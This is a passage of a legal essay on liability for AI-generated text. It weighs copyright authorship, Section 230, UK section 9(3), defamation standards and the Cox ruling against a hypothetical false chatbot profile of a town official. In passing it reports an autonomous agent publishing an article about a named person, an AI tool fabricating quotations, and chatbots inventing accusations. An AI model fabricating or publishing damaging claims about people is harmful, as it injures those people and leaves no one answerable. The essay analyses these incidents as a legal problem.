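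A business may have an easier route. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, says that false statements by Google's AI cost it $24.7 million in 2024. If the courts treat the company as a private plaintiff, it may need to prove only negligence. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported that a judge sent the case back to state court in January 2026 because Google had filed too late to move it to federal court.

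Starbuck sued Meta over its chatbot's false statements that he was at the Capitol riot. Meta settled in August 2025, avoiding a ruling on chatbot defamation, and hired him to advise it on political bias in its chatbot. *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* noted late that year that no US court had yet awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. The later rulings for Starbuck and Keene only allow their cases to continue.

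The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted the eighth and ninth American libel suits over AI output in June. In both, the plaintiffs say that AI summaries exaggerated accusations in real documents. Courts have long handled similar complaints about newspapers, so how AI works may matter less in these cases than in those about wholly invented crimes.

A regional court in Munich went further on May 28, 2026, when it held Google directly responsible for false AI Overviews about two publishing companies and ordered it not to repeat them, according to PPC Land. The order was a preliminary injunction, not an award of damages, and German law does not require proof of fault for such an injunction. An American public figure who mainly wants false statements to stop has no equally direct remedy.

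The official would also have to prove malice to win against the resident. Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), failing to check a story is not reckless unless the speaker had serious doubts about it. A resident who made up the accusation and asked a chatbot to write it well would be liable, but one who sincerely believed what the chatbot produced might not be. Sweden's responsible editor could not avoid liability this way. The chatbot's disclaimer, which helps the developer, might hurt the resident by making it harder for him to say that he had no reason for doubt.

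### Section 230 and material contribution

A website that carries a defamatory post usually has a defense that a newspaper lacks. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, no provider or user of an online service can be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". This protects both companies and individuals. It covers most civil claims but not intellectual property claims, so it would not help a developer accused of copyright infringement. The forum could rely on it if the official sued over the resident's post.

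The protection does not apply when the defendant is itself a provider of the content. The statute defines a provider as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Almost every website does something to the material it carries, so courts have had to decide how much involvement makes a site a provider. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a site develops content when it contributes materially to what makes the content allegedly unlawful. The housing site was responsible for the allegedly discriminatory answers to questions about sex, sexual orientation and children because it had required users to answer them, but it was not responsible for what users chose to write in an open comments box.

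Two rulings from March 24, 2026, show how the material-contribution test applies to AI. In both cases, people who had lost money in stock scams sued Meta over advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used Meta's AI tools to generate the advertisements' text and images. Judge Richard Seeborg denied Meta Section 230 protection at that stage. He reasoned that the scammers had supplied the inspiration, but the language was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements written by scammers, and Seeborg held that Section 230 protected the company.

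*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 covers output a model copies from a user or a source, but not anything new it generates. On that reading, an AI summary that quoted a false accusation word for word might be protected, but one that exaggerated it would not be.

Seeborg's account of who wrote the advertisements is close to the Copyright Office's account of prompting, but the Office concludes that the generated words have no author, while Seeborg attributed them to Meta, the company that ran the system. Section 230 also allows for shared responsibility through the phrase "in whole or in part", so Meta could be responsible for the advertisements along with the scammers.

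Meta also argued in *Bouck* that software had screened the advertisements, so no employee had seen the obvious signs of fraud. Seeborg called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to give the job to software. He rejected much the same excuse that AB 316 prohibits, without relying on that law. Eric Goldman's blog criticizes him for moving too quickly past the question of when a company knows what its machine has processed. The criticism matters for defamation, where a public figure's case can fail because no person knew the statement was false.

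The plaintiffs in *Bouck* still lost. In June, Seeborg dismissed their case under a federal statute that bars many state-law suits over false statements in securities sales. Their argument that Meta had helped create the advertisements made the case one about Meta's own false statements, which the statute covers. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason. Even when a company loses the protection of Section 230, the plaintiff must still prove the claim.

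The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter say it was unprecedented for Seeborg to treat AI-generated advertisements as Meta's creation. They argue that he could instead have relied on material contribution, which resembles helping someone else commit a wrong. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a court in the same district held that a website could use generative AI to moderate posts and remain protected. The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes that the court has not set a fixed rule.

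The better view is that Section 230 does not protect developers of chatbots that generate their own answers. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the section as a congressman, takes that position in Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Google did not rely on Section 230 when it moved to dismiss Starbuck's suit, and Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI had not used it against claims that its chatbot harmed a child. These would have been natural cases for the defense, though the companies may have had other reasons for leaving it out.

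Section 230 also protects a "user," which could weaken the official's case. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that the statute protected a woman who had reposted another person's article online. If a chatbot's developer is the provider of its output, a resident who copied that output onto the forum might claim the same protection. This argument is largely untested. It should fail if he put the accusation in his prompt, because he would have contributed the defamatory part. It would be stronger if he had asked an innocent question and the chatbot had invented the bribe. If it succeeded, the official would have to sue the developer instead, and prove that someone there knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was.

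## The case for using authorship as the model

The official could sue the developer, the resident and the forum over the false profile and lose to all three, each on a different defense. She would be better off if the law had attached a person to the text before anyone posted it. Copyright law seems to do something similar, since nobody can register a work without pointing to a human contribution. The argument for copying this arrangement has four premises:

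1. The law gives the position of author only to human beings.
2. Anyone who wants the benefit of copyright must therefore put a human into the work and say what that human did.
3. The control test picks out the person who controlled the content.
4. Whoever controlled the content should answer for it.

If all four are true, a similar requirement for AI output would keep a responsible human attached to it.

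Suppose a chatbot drafts a profile of an official, and a freelance writer wants the copyright in it. She can't name the chatbot as the author, so she rewrites the draft and describes her contribution in the copyright application. If a story in the profile turns out to be false, it seems fair to ask her why she left it in, since she worked through the text and could have removed it. Nobody has to trace the profile back to her, because she identified herself when she applied.

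The authorship model is also consistent with Matthias's principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Under it, people would be responsible for a machine's output only if they had shaped the text, which Copyright Office examiners already check.

### Joining ownership to accountability

In *Generating Rembrandt* (2024, first published in 2017), the law professor Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid argues that whoever gets the rights in AI output should also be responsible for it. Her title refers to The Next Rembrandt, a 2016 project in which software analyzed about 350 paintings and produced a new portrait in Rembrandt's style. Engineers, historians and art experts worked on the project, so it was unclear who should own the portrait or be responsible if it infringed someone's rights.

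Yanisky-Ravid lists eight possible owners of an AI-generated work: the programmers, the suppliers of training data, the people who give the system feedback, the system's owner, its operator, the buyer of the product, the government and the public. She concludes that none has a direct claim, because the system makes creative choices that they could not predict. In her view, a programmer has no more right to the output than a piano maker has to the melodies other people play on the piano.

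She proposes treating the AI system as the user's employee. As with a work made for hire, the user would get the copyright and be responsible for infringement and other harm. For The Next Rembrandt, the user would be the bank ING, which she identifies as the project's operator. She relies on the property scholars Hanoch Dagan and Michael Heller, who hold that ownership involves accountability to other people as well as the right to exclude them.

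Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues (2025) brought the idea to the Supreme Court in *Brief of Amici Curiae*, a friend-of-the-court brief supporting Thaler. They proposed assigning "ownership and accountability to the end-users or owners" of AI systems. They argued that this would encourage people to use AI carefully and might also help with harms that fall under tort and criminal law. But the brief gives accountability only a few sentences and is mostly about economic growth, foreign competition and the needs of small businesses and disabled artists. An earlier brief to the appeals court, Yanisky-Ravid, Chen and colleagues' *Brief of Legal Professors* (2024), did not mention accountability in its summary of argument.

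These scholars accept the conclusion of the four-premise argument but reject its first premise. They want copyright to cover works that no human created, and they cite corporations as proof that the law already accepts nonhuman authors. In their view, the rules on who owns a work determine who is responsible, and the human-authorship requirement gets in the way. In *Thaler*, the appeals court rejected the comparison with employment, but a legislature could still adopt it.

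Copyright ownership would be a poor basis for liability. Someone who inherits the copyright in a libelous book, for example, does not become liable for the copies that the publisher sold years earlier. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues write that a hiring party accepts responsibility for copyright infringement caused by the work, but the two sections of the Copyright Act they cite define works made for hire and determine who owns them, without making anyone liable. Employers are liable for their employees' wrongs under a separate rule that does not depend on who owns the copyright.

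The separate rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit on the job does not fit AI well either, because a chatbot cannot commit a legal wrong for which its user could be liable. Yanisky-Ravid also allows the system to count as an independent contractor, which she thinks suits a system that acts autonomously. But people who hire independent contractors are usually not liable for the contractors' wrongs, so this comparison would give more protection to someone who left an agent like MJ Rathbun to run by itself than to someone who supervised a chatbot closely.

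Yanisky-Ravid rejects strict liability for individuals as unjust and inefficient because AI systems are so unpredictable. Yet her own model would hold users responsible for output they could not have predicted, and give them a copyright in return. That is a reasonable exchange for a bank that wants to sell a portrait, but the copyright would mean little to the resident who posted the profile and probably never thought about owning it. A legislature could make him liable by statute, as Ohio's House Bill 469 would, without making him an author or an employer.

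### Authors and defendants

Another possible basis for comparing authors with responsible people is that several of the features Millett found in the Copyright Act's authors would also make someone worth suing.

| Feature of an author | Why it matters in a lawsuit | Whether a corporation has it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | A defendant with assets can pay damages | Yes |
| Signature | A signature can commit someone to a contract, a settlement or a sworn statement | Yes, through its officers |
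| Domicile | Courts in a defendant's home state can hear claims about events elsewhere | Yes, where it is incorporated and where it has its headquarters |
| Intention | Fraud and actual malice depend on what the defendant meant or knew | Only through the people who work for it |
| Lifespan | Prison is a punishment only for a living person | No |
| Heirs | They matter little, since a plaintiff can often sue a dead person's estate | No |

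The overlap arises because the law needs a legal person both to own a copyright and to pay a judgment. A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties, and it typically has property, a signature and a domicile. A machine is not a legal person, which is largely why it can be neither an owner nor a defendant.

But someone can be an author without being worth suing. Coverture kept the married authors in Millett's example from owning their copyrights. It also meant that anyone injured by a married woman generally had to sue her husband along with her, and he was liable for what she had done. Her lack of property made her a poor defendant, but it didn't make her any less an author. A six-year-old who draws a picture today is also its author, but she has no money, and some states presume that a child of that age cannot be negligent.

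Corporations have no life or mind, yet an injured person would usually rather sue a corporation than an individual, because a corporation is easier to find and has more money. For example, Starbuck sued Google rather than the engineers who built its chatbots. The features that make a defendant worth suing are mostly those of legal persons, which need not be human.

A legislature can also create those features. Corporations own property and have domiciles because the law says they do, and Delaware's proposed AIC would extend both to autonomous firms. Such a firm could be worth suing, but a picture it made without any human contribution would still have no author under *Thaler*.

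The comparison therefore supports a requirement that some legal person be liable for AI output, which a company could satisfy without involving any particular employee. It does not show that the responsible party must be human. The better reason to require a human is answerability. A corporation can pay damages for a false story from its own funds, but it needs a person to explain why it published the story. Intention is the feature in the table closest to answerability, and a corporation has intentions only through its staff.

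### Whether only humans can be authors

The first premise is too strong as stated, because the law also treats companies as authors when they hire people to create works. More accurately, copyright exists only if a human being created the work in the first instance. This still supports the second premise, since a company that wants a copyright needs a human somewhere in the process. But anyone borrowing the rule would have to decide whether to hold responsible the creator or the company that replaces her as legal author.

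Thaler disputed that the Copyright Act requires every author to be a natural person. According to Crouch (2026), in *“Anonymous Work” and the AI Author Fight*, Thaler's final brief to the Supreme Court relied on the Act's definition of an anonymous work as one on whose copies "no natural person is identified as author". Thaler argued that Congress would not have needed this category if every author had to be a natural person. The argument is unconvincing because the definition concerns whether a name appears on the copies, so it also covers a novel whose human author left her name off the title page.

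Other courts had reached similar conclusions before *Thaler*. Millett cited decisions that denied authorship to nature and to animals, and another that, as the Department of Justice noted, refused to extend copyright to works by celestial beings. Blaszczyk (2023), in *Impossibility of Emergent Works' Protection in U.S. and EU Copyright Law*, goes further, arguing that copyright in a work with no human source is conceptually impossible. Copyright protects original expression, and in his view only an author can express anything. Without an author, there is no "work" in the legal sense, only material that anyone may use, like a fact or an idea.

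That describes American law well, but other legal systems have done what he considers impossible. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues list statutes in Ireland, New Zealand, India, South Africa and Hong Kong that, like the British one of 1988, give the copyright to whoever made the necessary arrangements. Ireland is particularly difficult for Blaszczyk because it belongs to the European Union, although its statute may conflict with EU law. A legislature can adopt or reverse the human-authorship requirement. In the United States the corrected premise is true for now, but it rests on a statute that Congress could amend and that the Supreme Court has not interpreted on this point.

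### Barring the machine without choosing a human

The bar on machine authors is the easiest part of copyright law to apply to accountability. Judges don't have to decide who was creative, or even how someone produced a text. The bar doesn't require anyone to print a name, so it avoids the main objection in *Talley* and *McIntyre*, and it applies whether or not anybody wants a copyright. California's AB 316 already sets a similar rule for liability, and the medical journals' rule on chatbots does so for research articles.

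The bar rules out one candidate but does not determine which of the others, if any, qualifies. In Indonesia, for example, a monkey called Naruto took photographs of itself with a camera belonging to David Slater, a nature photographer. An animal-rights group sued Slater on the monkey's behalf, and in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) a federal appeals court held that animals cannot sue under the Copyright Act. The monkey's loss did not make Slater the author. He claimed a British copyright in the picture, but as Yanisky-Ravid notes, the U.S. Copyright Office lists a photograph taken by a monkey as a work that nobody can copyright.

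The result was different in *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), a dispute over a book that both sides believed celestial beings had dictated. The court did not treat the beings as authors, but it found enough human creativity for copyright in the work of the people who had questioned them and arranged the answers. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), another appeals court held that an artist had no copyright in a large wildflower garden he had planted in a Chicago park, partly because most of the garden's form came from nature. In each case, the judges had to do more than rule out a nonhuman author to decide whether a person was the author.

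Blaszczyk describes two steps in that further inquiry. A court asks whether a person in fact caused the output to exist, and then whether that person contributed enough to be its author. Copyright law can accept the answer that nobody did, because the work then enters the public domain. For the official, the same answer would mean that a false story about her was circulating and no one had to explain or correct it.

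More people could also be responsible for an AI system's output than for a photograph taken by a monkey. Issues in Science and Technology's *Generative AI Is a Crisis for Copyright Law* asks whether accountability lies with the researchers who gathered the training data, the company that trained the model or the user who wrote the prompt. Yanisky-Ravid's model assigns it to the user, but she describes the user both as the person who instructs the system and as the one who takes the financial risk of running it. When someone searches for Starbuck and Google's system generates a false summary, the searcher gave the instruction and Google took the financial risk. It would be absurd to hold the searcher responsible for false information that Google's system gave him.

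Yanisky-Ravid's criterion avoids this result because she wants the law to choose "the most efficient entity" to control the system. For a search summary, that is plainly Google. For the false profile, it might be the resident, who could have read the text and asked about the builder before posting it, or the developer, who could have made the chatbot less likely to invent a bribe. To choose between them, a court would have to judge who could have prevented the harm, which it could do even if neither was the author.

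## Where the control test finds no one, or the wrong person

If the resident typed one line into the chatbot and posted whatever came back, he determined none of the false profile's expression. He therefore fails the control test, and the profile has no author. The argument for borrowing copyright's rule rests on the assumptions that the test identifies the person who controlled the content and that this person should answer for it. Here the test identifies nobody, and in other cases it identifies someone who had little to do with the harm.

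### When a text has no author

Copyright law can leave a work without an author because almost nobody is worse off. Jason Allen can still print and sell the picture that the Copyright Office refused to register. He may be unable to stop others from doing the same, but they benefit.

The official would be worse off if people had to answer only for expression they had determined, because no one would have to answer to her for the profile. An applicant who fails the control test can rewrite the article and claim copyright in the changes, but the official had no part in making the profile and can do nothing now to give it an author.

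Such a rule would also encourage people to do less. The control test gives copyright applicants a reason to contribute more, but someone who expected to be held responsible for a text would gain by typing a short prompt and leaving the output alone. A resident who rewrote half of the profile to make it more accurate could be worse off than one who changed nothing.

The lack of evidence would favor the resident too. Allen weakened his claim by refusing to disclose his prompts. If the official had to prove that the resident determined the wording, the same refusal would protect the resident. A legislature could instead make the resident prove that he did not determine it, but he could do so by showing his one-line prompt.

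The control test can also divide a text into parts, as the Office offered to do with Allen's picture. This makes sense for deciding what someone owns. But suppose the resident rewrote the profile's opening paragraph and left the bribe in the fourth paragraph as the chatbot wrote it. He would be the author of the opening paragraph, so under the authorship model he would be responsible only for that paragraph, which did no harm.

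Texts without authors become more common as AI systems act more autonomously. A resident who drafts the profile himself and has a chatbot correct the grammar is its author. If he only asks for a profile of the official, he supplies the subject and the chatbot determines almost everything else. If he sets up an agent to post about town politics every morning, the agent may choose the subject too.

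Unless MJ Rathbun's operator supplied the wording, the agent's article about Scott Shambaugh has no author under the control test. But the operator set the agent to work and could presumably have restricted what it published or shut it down. This is the control over a machine's actions that Matthias had in mind, and a person can have it without controlling the machine's sentences. Someone who edits a chatbot's draft line by line usually has both kinds of control, while an agent's operator may control only its actions. A victim especially needs a responsible human when no one was reading the output.

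More capable systems will not always make it harder to identify an author. Newer image models allow step-by-step edits, so a patient user might pass the control test more often than Allen could in 2022. The problem arises when people leave the system to work alone, which is a large part of the reason to use an agent.

### The person who made "the arrangements necessary"

A legislature can fill the gap by choosing a different criterion. When a computer-generated work has no human author, section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as its author. Copyright in such a work lasts for 50 years.

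The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, explains that when a general-purpose AI system responds to a prompt, this person will usually be whoever entered the prompt. The resident would therefore be the legal author of the false profile, although he chose none of its words. Courts have seldom applied the section, but one of the few cases suggests that the developer may be the author instead. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), an English judge held that the designer of a pool video game, not the player, had made the arrangements for the images on the screen. If an agent chose its own subject, it would also be unclear whether the operator or the developer was the author, because the text would depend on arrangements made by both. The British criterion therefore nearly always identifies someone, but it may not be obvious who.

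The British government now proposes to abolish this protection. When Parliament was considering the provision in the 1980s, the trade secretary, Lord Young, called it the first copyright legislation to deal specifically with artificial intelligence and hoped it would encourage investment. The report found little evidence that anyone uses it. In the government's online survey, 78% of those who answered the questions about the provision opposed keeping it. OpenAI told the government that removal would not affect the company because it claims no copyright in its systems' output.

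The law is also contradictory. Section 9(3) covers only original works, and British courts now define an original work as one that expresses its author's own creative choices. A work with no human author could hardly meet that definition. The UK government thinks a court would still try to give the section some effect, since Parliament plainly meant it to have one, but the government cannot say how a court would do so.

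The government plans to keep monitoring how people use the protection and to remove it if no evidence of its value appears, but it does not seem to be in a hurry. In a letter dated October 13, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), culture committee chair Caroline Dinenage asked a minister which department was now in charge of the subject and noted that the government had yet to explain what regulatory action it would take.

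The case for repeal is about whether machine-made works deserve a reward, so it is not an objection to using the same criterion to decide who should answer for a text. British law will also keep the criterion for other purposes. The producer of a sound recording is the person who makes the arrangements necessary for it, and the government expects AI-generated music and video to remain eligible for protection as recordings and films. If the resident had software read the false profile aloud, the recording could still have an owner after repeal, even though the text would not. But section 9(3) confers only ownership, so Parliament would have to write a separate rule to make the same person explain or correct anything.

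### Expression, creation and adoption

Even when the control test identifies an author, that author may be the wrong person to hold responsible. One reason is that copyright covers how a text expresses something, while the harm often comes from what the text claims. The official objects to the bribery claim, and the story would hurt her just as much if it were worded differently.

Suppose the resident invents the bribe and the chatbot writes the profile around it. He contributed an idea and the software chose the words, so he is not the author, and under the control test he would not be responsible for the accusation he made up. Now suppose the chatbot invents the bribe, and a freelance editor who believes the story rewrites every sentence before the resident posts it. She is the author of the new wording, so under the test she would be responsible for the accusation, even though she only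 improved its style.

Wording sometimes causes the harm. The quotations that an AI tool made up for Ars Technica misrepresented Shambaugh because he had never said those words. But if a text discloses the official's home address or gives the wrong dose of a medicine, the information causes the harm, and the test would apply to the surrounding prose instead.

Timing is another difficulty. As the U.S. Copyright Office notes, the author's rights attach at the moment of creation. Someone who writes a poem and puts it in a drawer is its author immediately, and remains so whatever happens to the poem. But a false profile of the official usually harms her only when someone posts it, and that person might be the resident's relative, who found the text in a shared account and had no part in creating it.

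Responsibility can also change after publication. If the official sends the forum's owner proof that the story is false, the owner knows about the problem and can take the profile down, but this does not make him its author. A test that considers only how a text was created is therefore especially bad at identifying who should correct it.

Adopting a text can make a person liable for it but cannot make that person its author. In the Copyright Office's view, Allen did not become an author by approving Midjourney's picture. In defamation law, however, someone who repeats a false accusation is generally as liable as the person who first made it, unless a defense such as Section 230 applies. Otherwise, anyone could spread a damaging story without being liable by attributing it to someone else.

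The claim that whoever controlled the content should answer for it is still partly right. A person who decides what a text will assert, and then publishes it, should normally have to defend it. But he can do both without deciding the wording of any sentence, and the control test would then miss him. The test would pick out the freelance editor, who decided the wording of every sentence but may have had no reason to doubt the story.

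### Who infringes when an AI system copies

Copyright law itself does not use authorship to decide who has to pay for a wrong. Anyone who violates one of the owner's exclusive rights is an infringer, and direct infringement requires neither intent nor knowledge that the work was under copyright. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. An owner can choose these sums instead of proving her losses.

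Machines made it harder to tell who had done the copying, and courts responded with a requirement called volition. The requirement is mainly about causation, although the word suggests intention. One court asked "who actually presses the button". For example, when a cable customer recorded a television program with a remote recording service, the company's equipment made the copy, but the customer had chosen the program and started the recording. The court treated the customer as the person who made the copy.

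The legal scholar Michael Goodyear applies this requirement to AI in *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024). He imagines a student, Shane, who asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude for a love song for his boyfriend. Shane sets the lyrics to music and posts a recording on YouTube, where it gets 100,000 views. He doesn't realize that the lyrics closely resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story". Shane asked only for a generic love song, and Anthropic probably tried to prevent infringing output.

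Goodyear argues that in most cases no human caused the infringement, though he accepts that a user who sets out to obtain a copy, or a developer whose system infringes most of the time, may have done so. He relies on the Copyright Office's finding that users and developers lack enough control over the output to be its authors, and reasons that they also lack the control needed to be infringers. He therefore proposes that courts treat the AI system as an artificial legal person and as the direct infringer.

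Humans would have only secondary liability, meaning liability for someone else's infringement. A user or company that encouraged the system to infringe would be liable, as would a developer that knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. Goodyear suggests a "notice-and-revision" test for developers. Once Swift's lawyers told Anthropic about Shane's lyrics, the company would have to take steps to prevent similar copying. He thinks automatic liability would discourage new companies from entering the market and would prevent little infringement, because developers cannot control their systems precisely.

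The proposal is valuable because it treats the control test as a real test of liability. If whoever determines the expression is liable for it, and the software determined it, then the software is the wrongdoer. This follows fairly directly from applying the third and fourth premises to a text that no human controlled, and it is the opposite of what someone looking for a responsible human wants.

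But Goodyear's own example does not support making the machine the only direct infringer. Shane recorded and uploaded the song, so he caused those acts, whoever chose the words. Copying, distributing and publicly performing a work are separate exclusive rights, and his lack of control matters at most to the earlier step, when Claude produced the lyrics. Similarly, the resident may not have caused the chatbot to invent a bribe, but he posted the story on the forum.

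Goodyear also infers too quickly that someone who doesn't control expression lacks volition. A person who photocopies a novel determines none of its expression but still makes the copy. Goodyear might answer that this person chose the novel, while Shane never chose "Love Story". That distinction is fair to Shane, but it helps a developer less, because the developer chose its training material.

The Munich Regional Court used that reasoning against OpenAI in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, decided on November 11, 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The court found that the lyrics were embedded in OpenAI's models, and that both this storage and the output infringed copyright. It rejected OpenAI's argument that the users who entered the prompts were responsible for the output. It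 held OpenAI responsible because the company ran the models, had chosen the lyrics as training data, and was answerable for the models' design and for what they had memorized.

The Munich judges agreed with Goodyear that the model generates the specific content of the output, but they drew the opposite conclusion because they attributed the model's work to the company that operates it. They relied partly on the simplicity of the prompts, so a user who spent hours getting a chatbot to produce lyrics might fare worse. The ruling was a first-instance decision under German law and does not bind American courts. In China, the Guangzhou Internet Court had already held an AI provider liable in 2024 for output that infringed the copyright in the Japanese superhero Ultraman.

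The court rejected one part of GEMA's case, the claim that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled versions of their lyrics to them. That claim resembles the official's complaint more than the copying claim does. A court can therefore hold a company responsible for the words its system copied without holding it responsible for what the system wrongly said about a person.

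Legal personhood for AI would also need more support than Goodyear provides. He says the law already treats corporations and pet animals as legal persons. But corporations have assets and people to run them, which a chatbot lacks, and pets are a weak example because American law generally treats them as property. Goodyear recognizes that an AI system has no money to pay damages, so his scheme depends on secondary liability to reach someone who can pay.

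### *Cox* and secondary liability

The US Supreme Court removed most of the legal basis for that part of the scheme on March 25, 2026, in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al*. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music copyright owners sent it 163,148 notices identifying accounts that people had used to share music illegally. Sony said that Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury found Cox liable for, among other things, contributing to the infringement of 10,017 works, and awarded $1 billion.

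All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributory infringement. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a company is liable on this basis only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the company induced the infringement, for instance by advertising its software as a way to get free music, or that it tailored the service to infringement, so that the service had no substantial lawful use. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough, even if the company keeps serving them.

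In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), the law professor Tyler Ochoa writes that the majority in *Cox* seemingly rejected the standard of knowledge plus material contribution, which federal appeals courts had used for more than 50 years. Goodyear's notice-and-revision test for developers is a version of that standard. A general-purpose chatbot has many lawful uses, and developers do not normally advertise it as a means of copying songs. After *Cox*, a developer that ignored a letter about Shane's lyrics would probably not be liable for contributory infringement. Under Goodyear's proposal, Swift could then be left with a claim only against a machine, which owns nothing.

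The justices did not rule on vicarious liability, the other kind of secondary liability. It applies to a defendant that can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement, even if the defendant does not know about it. AI developers can supervise their systems more closely than Cox could supervise its subscribers. But the appeals court in *Cox* had found no direct profit because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, and many people pay for chatbots the same way.

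Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting contributory liability to two situations, and would have left room for other theories, such as aiding and abetting. She also warned that internet providers would now have little reason to comply with a 1998 law that protects them from some copyright claims on several conditions, including a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to sue AI companies when their users infringe, and notes that Congress could change the rule. In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, Mann expects lawyers to cite *Cox* in disputes about AI systems that stray when nobody "intentionally" designed them to.

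*Cox* covers companies that provide a service to infringers, not companies that infringe themselves, so copyright owners have a stronger reason to argue, as GEMA did, that the developer is the direct infringer. The same issue has reached the EU's highest court in a suit by Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) treats as a separate question whether the chatbot's provider is the one that uses the articles. Szpunar advised the court on November 3 that chatbot answers can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). His advice does not bind the judges.

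Even a broad ruling against Google would not help someone in the official's position. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that an answer may infringe if it follows an article's phrasing too closely, but that anyone may use the facts. A chatbot that misstated those facts in its own words would not infringe publishers' copyright. Szpunar himself cautioned that intellectual property law can address only a small fraction of AI's consequences.

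### The false profile under each rule

The differences between these rules are easiest to see when the resident's conduct varies but the text stays the same. The table assumes that he asked for a profile of the official without mentioning a bribe, that the chatbot or agent invented the story, and that he changed nothing. It leaves out Section 230 and defamation claims against the developer. The infringement row assumes that the profile also contained passages copied from a newspaper, and the last row assumes that the forum had an editor with authority over every post.

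| Rule | He read the text and posted it | He posted it without reading it | He left posting to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US control test | No one | No one | No one |
| UK section 9(3) | The resident, who entered the prompt | The resident | Probably the resident, possibly the agent's developer |
| Direct copyright infringement | The resident, for posting the copy | The resident | Unsettled: the resident or the developer |
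| Goodyear's proposal, extended to defamation | The AI system | The AI system | The AI system |
| Defamation of a public official | The resident, if he knew the story was false or seriously doubted it | Probably no one, unless he deliberately avoided learning the truth | Probably no one, unless he knew the agent was likely to publish falsehoods |
| Defamation of a private person | The resident, if he was careless about the truth | Probably the resident, because posting it unread was careless | The resident, if it was careless to let the agent post unsupervised |
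| A responsible-editor rule like Sweden's | The editor | The editor | The editor |

The control test gives the same result in all three columns. Most people would see a considerable difference between a man who read the accusation and posted it anyway and a man whose agent posted it while he slept. An examiner cannot detect this difference, because reading a text does not change its expression. Goodyear's proposal makes almost as little allowance for it, although he would also hold responsible a human who had encouraged the system to do wrong.

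Defamation law does consider the resident's conduct, but when the victim is a public official, the resident is oddly at most risk of liability if he read the profile and doubted it, and at less risk if he never read it. A private victim would have a stronger case, because it is careless to post an accusation against a named neighbor without reading it. The official's difficulty therefore comes partly from the protection American law gives to criticism of public officials, and she would face some of it even if the resident had written every word himself.

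Section 9(3) and the Swedish rule always identify someone, because they depend on a person's role rather than on what he wrote or knew. They can also identify someone who did nothing wrong, which was Matthias's concern. The resident might have set up his agent to summarize council meetings, checked its work for a month, and then woken up to find that it had accused the official of taking a bribe. Making him pay heavy damages would be harsh. Requiring him to explain what he had told the agent to do and to have it withdraw the accusation would be much less harsh, and he is better placed than anyone else in town to do both.

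## Why a benefit does not reach people who would rather not be found

The resident can best explain what he told his agent to do, but the official can ask him only if she knows who he is. The argument for borrowing copyright's rule offers a way to identify him. Its second premise is that anyone who wants a copyright must involve a human in the work and say what that human did. This is roughly true, but the resident doesn't want a copyright and may have good reason to stay hidden.

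### When coming forward pays

A person will usually come forward if the benefit is worth more than the expected cost that coming forward adds. The expected cost is the cost of having to answer for the content multiplied by the chance of having to do so, so a 5% chance of a $100,000 judgment has an expected cost of $5,000. Only the added cost counts, because a victim may trace people who stay hidden anyway. Let B be the benefit, C the cost of having to answer, p the chance of bearing that cost after coming forward, and q the chance of bearing it while staying hidden. Coming forward is worthwhile when B is greater than (p − q) × C.

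We can compare a film studio that used AI for some of its effects with the anonymous owner of a website who has a chatbot invent a news story about the official. The owner collects advertising money for a few days and then abandons the site. The figures in the table are invented.

| | The studio's film | The false news post |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the copyright (B) | $20 million | $1 |
| Cost of having to answer (C) | $5 million | $100,000 |
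| Chance of that if identified (p) | 2% | 5% |
| Chance of that if not identified (q) | 2% | 0.2% |
| Expected cost added by coming forward | $0 | $4,800 |
| Does it pay to come forward? | Yes | No |

The studio's contracts, cast and distributors would identify it whatever it wrote on a form, so it gains nothing by hiding. Even if hiding removed the risk, the studio would save an expected $100,000 but put a $20 million copyright in doubt. The website's owner, by contrast, gets his advertising money with or without a copyright, and he will have moved on before anyone copies the story.

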